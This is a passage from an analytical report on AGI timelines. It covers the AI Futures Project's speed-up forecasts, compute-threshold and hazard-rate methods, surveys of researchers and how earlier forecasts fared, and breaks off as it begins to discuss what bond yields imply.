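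The evidence on the doubling time is thinner. Anthropic's surveys gave a 1.25x speed-up in September 2025 and a 4x speed-up seven months later, so the gain over 1x rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Mythos Preview, was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

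If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the exaggeration cancels out of the doubling time. But the two surveys don't measure quite the same thing. The first figure is a median among people chosen from the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Two points also can't show whether the growth is exponential. Public tests of ability provide enough data to check this kind of assumption. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures and compared how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines did best, with the later one steeper.

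The threshold, by contrast, has little effect on the date. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, delays the Automated Coder only until September 2028. This is why the group now prefers speed-ups to time horizons. Nobody knows whether an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of a month, ten years or infinite length, and the choice can move the date by years.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog made the more basic objection that making programmers faster may not lead to replacing them. If AI multiplies what people do, output without people is zero, however large the multiplier. One reply was that AI is already gradually taking over the work and will eventually do all of it.

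If AI does part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, a speed-up of 2 means that people still do half the work, and a speed-up of 20 means that they still do 5%. Whether a company could dismiss its engineers depends on what that 5% is. If it resembles the work AI already does, AI will soon do it too. If it consists of deciding what the software should do and noticing when the AI's output doesn't match what was intended, the speed-up could reach 20 or even 50 before any company risks dismissing its engineers.

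### The full model and the three forecasts

The group's full model simulates the growth of effective compute, which depends on computing power, the number of human researchers and how much of the research AI does. It then estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The model has three ways of setting that level, which the group calls anchors.

The anchor based on speed-ups works much like the simple calculation, except that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%. The share therefore reaches 100% instead of only approaching it, and the speed-up grows faster than exponentially near the end. Another anchor extrapolates METR's time horizons. The remaining one combines the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a guess at how much a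 company would earn on reaching the milestone. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors assume growth of five- to sevenfold a year from here on.

Revenue is the weakest evidence of the three. It can grow because a company sells the same model to more customers, and price competition between equally good companies can hold it down while their models improve. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that revenue may not track ability, and they give the most weight to speed-ups.

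Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors led to almost the same date. This agreement would be stronger evidence if three people had chosen the inputs independently, but the same person chose them all, knowing roughly what he already believed, and all three anchors use the same simulation of effective compute. The authors say that they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may have been subconsciously biased, and that Eli Lifland saw the simple model's output before he set his numbers for speed-ups.

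Each author then adjusted the output by judgement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defends this step openly as intuition, while arguing that a model helps to combine more considerations than anyone can hold in their head. Lifland moved his dates later because an earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, he had instinctively preferred 2030, and he now thinks he was right. He also worries about shortages of good training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%. The August forecasts were:

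| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people share evidence and a common model, but their medians are more than two years apart and their 90th-percentile dates are four decades apart. In the forum discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together over the years, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Forecasts also change over time. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the turn of the year to mid-2028 in the spring.

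All the dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The actual probability of reaching a milestone by a given date also depends on the chance of a slowdown. For example, if an Automated Coder had a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown, and there were a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2030, the probability would be 0.75 × 60%, or 45%.

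### From an Automated Coder to AGI

An Automated Coder is not AGI. It might be able to write any program an engineer could and still be unable to judge which experiment is worth running, read a contract as critically as a lawyer would, or get better at a job over a year. It matters for AGI because it would speed up AI research, though the bottlenecks described in the previous section limit that effect.

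The group therefore forecasts later milestones too. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on it than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the group means by AGI. This report uses AGI to mean AI that matches a well-educated adult, which is much less demanding, so AGI in this sense could come before TED-AI and perhaps even before a Superhuman AI Researcher.

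The time between an Automated Coder and TED-AI is hard to estimate because there is no trend to extrapolate, so Halstead explicitly adjusted the gap in his simulated futures. In a quarter of them, he made it at least six months, because real research has more steps that must happen in order than the model includes. In most of the others, he capped it at two, five or ten years, because the model ignores that AI could speed up chip production. Kokotajlo's August forecast had a median of November 2028 for TED-AI, a year after his median for the Automated Coder.

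None of these forecasts separates scaling from other routes. In the model, better data filtering and a completely new learning method both count as growth in effective compute. A forecaster who accepted the group's probability for TED-AI would still have to decide how much of it to attribute to scaling alone.

### What one new measurement did to the forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the August forecasts less than three months later, after METR estimated in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put that chance at about 23%.

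Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up by November as large as the 1.7 times that METR's figures imply. To revise the forecast, the group kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those futures, the median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because that ruled out many of the futures in which AI's help was growing fastest.

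Filtering treats the measurement as exact, but METR gave a wide range, and Toby Ord's reading of the public scores points to a smaller speed-up. An example shows how much this matters. Suppose the prior chance of a speed-up of 1.7 is 4%. If the speed-up is real, METR has a 50% chance of reporting it, and if it isn't, METR still has a 5% chance of reporting it by mistake. After the report, the probability that the speed-up is real is

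0.04 × 0.5 / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 29%

That is seven times higher than before but still far below the 100% that filtering assumes. The numbers are invented, and METR may be more reliable than they imply. But when a model gives less than a 4% chance to something that then seems to happen, the model may be wrong, and the few simulated futures that match may not be a good guide to what comes next. The authors looked for such faults and couldn't settle on an explanation.

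The forecasters also used simpler methods alongside filtering. One assumes that research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to test, keeps improving linearly at its recent rate, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the trend in how productive employees say AI makes them, and gives mid-2028. Both are harder to dismiss because they don't assume further acceleration, but they rely on data from inside a single company, and research taste is the ability that outside tests measure least well.

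Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and notes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly shift the forecast dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Naam objects that forecasts of this kind all overshoot the data on real work. The group's switch from time horizons to speed-ups partly answers this objection, because the speed-ups concern real work, but the main evidence for them is employees' own estimates, which weakens the answer.

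### Compute thresholds

Before anyone could measure time horizons or speed-ups, forecasters had to guess how much computation AGI would take and then ask when somebody could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most influential attempt in 2020, in a long draft report on what she called biological anchors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
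2. Use biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an equally capable AI. A person reaches adulthood and some expertise in about a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in the whole of evolution might have used 10⁴¹ FLOP. Four more anchors lay between these two. Three of them came from how much data a neural network of the brain's size would need, and the fourth came from the amount of information in the human genome.
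3. Give each anchor a weight, to get a probability distribution over the computation required.
4. Project how fast chips will get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of the distribution that lies below what a developer could afford in that year.

Cotra's median was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

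The second and third steps are the weak ones, because the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude and biology gives no basis for choosing among them. Researchers disagree even about the brain's own speed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at least 100,000 times higher than Cotra did. The largest training runs have probably used more than a hundred times the lifetime anchor without producing AGI, but Cotra had given that anchor little weight, so this is only weak evidence against her forecast. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was a bigger problem. She assumed that the computation needed for a given ability would halve every two to three years, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* later found a halving time of about eight months for pretraining. Using that figure instead brings every anchor within reach much sooner.

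In 2023, Epoch AI's "direct approach" tried to estimate the compute needed from the scaling formula for loss rather than from comparisons with the brain. If the floor in that formula is the true unpredictability of human writing, the loss above the floor measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell a model's text from a human's. As the loss falls, the judge needs more text to tell them apart. A model that could pass as a human expert over the length of a scientific paper could presumably write the paper, so the compute needed to train such a model is an upper limit on the compute needed to do the work.

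With the corrected DeepMind constants, a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP leaves the loss 0.069 above the floor. An ideal judge who starts from even odds needs total evidence of ln 99, or 4.6, to be 99% sure, and gathers it in about 67 tokens. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, the excess loss would have to fall to 0.00046, which would take about 10³⁸ FLOP, far beyond any feasible training run. But real judges are far from ideal. If a human expert needed 50 times as much text as an ideal judge, an excess loss of 0.023 would be enough, and the requirement would drop to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch estimates that a training run several times larger than that would be feasible by 2030.

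Varying the handicap of a human judge, which nobody has measured well, changes the answer by more than nine orders of magnitude. Post-training and test-time compute have also weakened the link between loss and ability that the method depends on. Forecasters now rely largely on trends in measured ability instead. The AI Futures model keeps the basic structure of Cotra's, with growing effective compute and an uncertain threshold, but it bases the threshold on how much AI helps programmers rather than on the computation neurons perform.

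### Yearly hazard rates

The last method skips mechanisms and asks, for each year, how likely AGI is to arrive in that year if it hasn't arrived before. This is the hazard rate. If the rates are h₁, h₂ and so on, then

P(AGI within n years) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

Any forecast by date implies a set of hazard rates, and calculating them is a good way to see what the forecaster assumes. Halstead's August forecast for the Automated Coder gave a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 and 90% by January 2050. It places 10 of the remaining 50 percentage points in 2029, so the hazard for that year is 20%.

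| Period | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|
| 2027 and 2028 | 25% |
| 2029 | 20% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 13% |
| 2035 to 2049 | 4.5% |

The rates fall for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that forecasters learn from each year that passes without AGI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that today's methods are nearly sufficient, with an annual hazard of 30%, and a 50% chance that something essential is missing, with an annual hazard of 1%. The hazard in the first year is 15.5%. After five years without AGI, it is much more likely that something essential is missing, and the hazard is down to about 5%, even though progress has not slowed.

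The second reason is that the inputs grow more slowly. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its forecasts have a long tail partly because computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly later on. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected this to slow progress, before counting any help from AI.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose AGI arrives when effective compute reaches some threshold. A forecaster who has no idea where the threshold lies gives each tenfold increase in effective compute a 12% chance of reaching it, if earlier increases haven't. While computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 2.7-fold, effective compute grows 6.75-fold, or 0.83 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The hazard is then 1 − 0.88^0.83, or 10% a year. If growth slows to 1.3-fold for computing power and 1.5-fold for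 efficiency, effective compute grows by only 0.29 of a tenfold increase a year, and the hazard drops to 3.6%.

AI's help with research could cancel that drop. If computing power grew only 1.3-fold a year but AI's help kept efficiency improving fivefold, effective compute would grow 6.5-fold and the hazard would stay at about 10%. A forecaster who expects the chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030 therefore assumes both that chips will be scarce and that AI won't be able to make up for the shortage with better methods.

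## The estimates on record and how earlier forecasts fared

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published many estimates of when AGI will arrive, but few address whether scaling alone will produce it. In each of two recent surveys on that question, more than half of the AI researchers doubted that current methods are enough.

### Surveys that ask about scaling

Sceptics most often cite the survey that AAAI ran for its March 2025 report. The Decoder reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

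The survey question set no deadline and covered every current approach, although The Decoder's headline mentions only language models. Both points make the result stronger for a forecast about 2031, because anyone who thinks scaling current approaches is unlikely ever to produce AGI must think scaling language models alone is at least as unlikely to do so within five years.

The wording is a bigger problem. Some respondents may have taken "scaling up" to mean only larger training runs, so they could have answered "unlikely" while expecting post-training and ordinary engineering to succeed. The answer is also imprecise, because someone who gives scaling a 5% chance and someone who gives it 30% could both choose "unlikely".

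The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students. A larger share of company researchers would probably have lowered the 76%, but not below half. If half of the corporate respondents called success unlikely, about 82% of everyone else must have done so for the total to reach 76%. Giving the two groups equal weight would then yield 66%.

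Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other agents that act in an environment. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people, all of whom were interested enough in the topic to choose it.

The answers are also old, since AAAI had collected them by March 2025, before language models could learn unfamiliar games efficiently or solve famous open problems. Some respondents would surely answer differently now. Others doubted scaling because models don't learn on the job, and nothing in 2026 has given them much reason to change their minds.

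In a newer online survey, run from 1 to 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked nearly the same question of 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. About 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods are enough, and 26% said they might be. The Romanian technology site Playtech describes the survey in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

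The two surveys don't show that doubt fell from 76% to 52% in a year and a half. Someone who thinks current methods "might" be enough could also have called success "unlikely" on AAAI's scale. Adding those people to those who think a breakthrough is needed gives 79%, about the same as before. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and these respondents were volunteers for an online survey, not a random sample.

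The Cybernews survey defined AGI much as this report does, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% of respondents said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. These groups total 68 of the 103 respondents. Since 54 respondents said AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 19 must have given both answers. Some of them may have been inconsistent, because it makes little sense to say that AGI exists and still needs a breakthrough. The rest expect the breakthrough soon. Doubts about scaling therefore don't reliably indicate when a researcher expects AGI.

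### Estimates of AGI by any route

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys on when AGI will arrive. The latest was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% responded, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Their answers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

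The same researchers didn't expect full automation of all occupations until 2098, 56 years after they expected machines to be able to do all tasks. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the survey's median date for AI to solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. That date is even harder to explain, because it is 12 years after machines were expected to do every task, including mathematics, better than people. Different respondents may have answered the two questions, but dates this inconsistent can't be treated as precise estimates.

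The researchers' median of 2042 is compatible with some chance of an early arrival. Respondents in the 2023 round gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a smooth curve through these points puts the chance by 2031 at about 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's survey of April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. AI that matches a well-educated adult should arrive well before AI that meets this definition. If the chance of LEAP's AGI arriving were the same every year, a median of 2050 would imply a chance of about 14%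 by the end of 2031. The figure would be higher if AGI is most likely to arrive during the present build-up of computing power.

The wording of a survey question can matter as much as the choice of respondents. An earlier LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked experts to estimate what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match. The published summary reported their estimates as the chance of each scenario, with 28% for the slow one and 23% for the rapid one. But every expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" while thinking there was almost no chance that most of it would. The institute later corrected its wording.

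*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) gives an extreme example of question wording affecting forecasts, taken from another of the institute's surveys. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median respondent gave 5%. When asked for it as one chance in some number, with examples of other rare events for comparison, the median respondent gave about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Few people think AGI by 2031 is that improbable, so the wording probably distorts forecasts of it less.

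Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner than the respondents to either survey. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reports that in early 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. TechBullion isn't a careful source (it gets the date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey wrong by seven years), but 2033 matches Metaculus's October 2025 date for its general system, which must be able to assemble a model car. Interpolating between 2029 and 2033 gives nearly 40% by 2031. The same forecasters would probably give a higher chance for purely cognitive AGI, which has no robotics requirement.

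The heads of AI companies expect AGI sooner still, though few of them give a probability. TechBullion reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that AGI would probably arrive within a few years, possibly by 2027. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave it about a 50% chance by 2030. He defines AGI more strictly than most, as a system that can do everything the human mind can, including the work of the greatest scientists and artists. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" first. The gaps he named include learning from a few examples, continual learning and long-term memory, and outside critics list similar ones. His 50% is therefore an estimate for AGI by any route, and his estimate for scaling alone must be lower.

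OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. The figure is his estimate of OpenAI's progress toward AGI, not a probability. At the time he expected AGI within a couple of years. By September he thought it had arrived, although AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition or test.

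Among independent commentators, Dwarkesh Patel has changed his mind the most. In 2023 he gave scaling a 70% chance of reaching AGI by 2040. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil was less convinced in a debate Patel hosted on 27 November. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, but his median date for full automation was 2040. The writer Yarrow Bouchard was far more sceptical, putting the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1% in October 2025.

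| Source and date | Event | Estimate | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI survey, published March 2025 | Scaling up current AI approaches yields AGI, no deadline | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely | Scaling alone |
| Cybernews survey, October 2026 | Current methods are enough for AGI, no deadline | 19% say yes, 26% maybe, 52% say a breakthrough is needed | Scaling alone |
| Patel, December 2023 | Scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, reaches AGI | 70% by 2040 | Scaling alone, broad reading |
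| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Any |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 | Any |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050 | Any |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | First general AI system, robotics included | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Any |
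| Hassabis, early 2026 | AI has every human cognitive ability | About 50% by 2030 | Any |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AGI | Probably within a few years, possibly by 2027 | Any |
| Brockman, September 2026 | AGI, undefined | Already here | Any |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030 | Any |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Any |
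| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Any |
| Bouchard, October 2025 | AGI | Below 0.1% within seven years | Any |

Nobody in the table gives a probability that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2031. Patel's 70% comes closest, but his deadline was 2040. The other dated forecasts cover AGI reached by any method, and the surveys about scaling don't specify a date.

### How forecasts from 2023 to 2025 turned out

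Predictions about AGI can't be scored yet, but many of the people who made them also predicted nearer milestones. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. In October 2026, he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened over 18 months.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
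| FrontierMath problems solved | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Todd | 6 hours by end of 2026 | On track in October |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
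| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI companies | Todd | $225 billion by end of 2026 | Perhaps too high |
| AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

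Todd judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have given good forecasts.

The FrontierMath error is larger than it looks. The best models were solving about a quarter of the problems in autumn 2025, soon after Todd made his forecast of 32%. He expected the odds of solving a problem to rise about 1.4-fold, and they rose almost fiftyfold. Todd says he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

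Others had made the same mistake before him. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a survey's median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was out of date by the end of 2024, when OpenAI reported 24% for o3. Bengio and colleagues later put the best models at only about 10% at the start of 2025, so how quickly the forecast failed depends on which test results one accepts.

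The forecast about unsolved mathematics had the biggest error. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected to wait almost 30 years, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came after 21 months. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 survey put such a result 27 years away. That moved the predicted date four years later, to 2050, while models were getting better at mathematics.

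More recent forecasts still greatly underestimated the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which at a constant yearly rate is only 6% for the first year. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

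The companies' financial plans were also too cautious. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, an online version of Todd's 2025 article, pointed out that Anthropic expected revenue of only $34.5 billion in 2027, and argued that this looked far too small for a company about to build AGI. The reader was right that the plan didn't assume AGI, but by September 2026 Anthropic was already earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

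Optimistic forecasts fared much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks 11 prominent public predictions. Five had been settled by September, and only one of those had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

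Todd and the ledger disagree mostly because they score and select forecasts differently. Todd measures how far a forecast was from the outcome, so a claim that comes true a year late is nearly right. The ledger records only whether the claim was true by the deadline. It also covers the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, whereas Todd relies mainly on forecasts made in answer to a panel's questions. Five settled claims are too few to estimate anyone's reliability. Still, the ledger is a useful check on Todd, because "only a little" too optimistic understates how far off Musk's prediction was.

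Some forecasts can't be scored. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Benaich scores his predictions every year, and he counts two of last year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But as Jason Lee points out, Benaich hasn't defined AGI, so he will have to do that before he can score this prediction next autumn.

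### How much this says about AGI

Underestimating AI progress on tests doesn't necessarily mean a forecaster expects AGI too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted 2025 test results about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

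Eli Lifland and Erdil could agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree mainly about what high scores imply. Someone who expects models to score 95% on every test and still be unable to run a company's accounts department won't change their mind when models reach those scores.

Forecasters can't correct the AGI dates simply by applying the size of the earlier errors. The AI Impacts respondents were about 28 years too late on mathematics, and subtracting 28 years from their date of 2042 for all tasks gives 2014. They also expected the wait for mathematics to be about 17 times as long as it was, and dividing their wait until 2042 by 17 gives a date around the start of 2026. Both dates are too early, because machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people. Machines succeeded at mathematics unusually early compared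 with other kinds of work.

How much the mathematical results should change a forecast depends on what each side expected beforehand. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the view that models' abilities are broad enough for AGI by 2031, and 70% to the view that models excel mainly where software can check the answers. If the broad view implied a 15% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by now and the narrow view 5%, the solution raises the probability of the broad view from 30% to 56%. If the narrow view implied 12%, it rises only to 35%. A sceptic who said in 2024 that AI would succeed first in mathematics, because proofs can be checked, has lost little credibility. Marcus has lost more, because he dismissed Schmidt's prediction and only later explained the successes by the ease of checking.

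Patel's change of mind has the same weakness. He cites progress in mathematics as a major reason to expect AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. That progress is strong evidence for fields where a program can score the work, including much of AI research, but weaker evidence for a job that takes a year to learn.

Forecasts about the economy did hold up. In 2025 Todd wrote that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he finds no large effects on output or employment so far. Most other forecasters had agreed with him, so the outcome is only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. If people who expect AGI soon gave a 90% chance of small effects by the end of 2026, and people who expect it late gave 98%, small effects would barely favour the second group.

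Many experts don't expect even rapid progress in AI to transform growth by 2030. *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In a scenario of moderate progress, respondents expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. In a scenario of rapid progress, only people from the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year. Small effects in 2026 are therefore compatible with AGI in 2030. They count only slightly against Brockman's view that AGI is already here, because companies take time to reorganise their work around new technology. That explanation will become less plausible the longer the effects stay small.

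### Incentives, selection and herding

Company heads benefit when people believe AGI is close. Many researchers regard the claims as marketing, according to Fortune (2025), because such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars being invested. Amodei's statement in the same article that AGI "could come as early as 2026" carried little risk for him, since nothing that happened in 2026 could have proved it wrong. But exaggeration alone doesn't explain the revenue figures. Anthropic's revenue projection was much too low, even though investors care more about revenue than about AGI. A company has reason to give investors a target it can beat, so its leaders may well exaggerate the technology while understating their sales forecasts.

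Sceptics also have a stake in the answer, because if scaling is enough, research on other approaches and companies founded to pursue them lose much of their value. In the AAAI survey, 79% of respondents to the questions on reasoning said the topic was relevant to their own research, and most of them expected human-level reasoning to depend heavily on symbolic techniques. They know the subject well and may be right, but a researcher who has spent 20 years on symbolic methods is no more neutral about the future of those methods than Brockman is about OpenAI's. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting language models.

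The way surveys choose respondents probably pushes their forecast dates later. AI Impacts invites people who publish at academic venues, and it says researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. These researchers see new models months before everyone else, but they also tend to own shares in their employers, so including more of them would add both information and bias.

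Collections of named forecasters probably lean the other way, toward earlier dates, because someone who thinks AGI is 40 years off has little reason to spend a career predicting it or to update a published date every quarter. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts 15 forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, and includes only those who had published dates with similar definitions. Most famous people in AI don't appear because they don't give precise forecasts. Medians also hide how much forecasters differ. In LEAP's forecasts, about half of the total variation comes from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

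The forecasters on FutureSearch's chart tend to revise their dates in the same direction. From 2023 to 2025 most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025 several moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community, and only Todd moved his earlier. Then everyone who updated between January and April 2026 expected AGI sooner than before. The trend seems to have continued, as by November Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

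The forecasters may have responded to the same news, as good forecasters should. But FutureSearch's author admits to having a fair idea of which way the next update will go, which suggests a mistake. Suppose a forecaster says 30% today but thinks there is an 80% chance of saying 40% in three months and a 20% chance of saying 25%. The average of those future forecasts is 37%, so the forecaster should say 37% now. Someone who waits for colleagues to revise their forecasts first will make a series of small revisions in the same direction.

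Forecasts also provide less independent confirmation when the forecasters read the same reports and one another's posts. If 15 forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of their forecasts is only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

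## What bond yields imply about expected AGI

Forecasters who read the same reports can all make the same mistake. Bond investors provide a partly separate check, because few of them publish dates for AGI and they can all lose money by misjudging the next few decades. The price of a government bond depends on how much people want money later rather than now, and AGI could change that a great deal.

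### Why expected AGI should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is the return a lender earns after inflation. US investors can read it from the yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures, so the yield rises when the price falls.

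In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates should be high if investors expect advanced AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect humanity to be extinct by then. When people save less, borrowers compete for less money and have to pay higher interest.

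The simplest version of the argument is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

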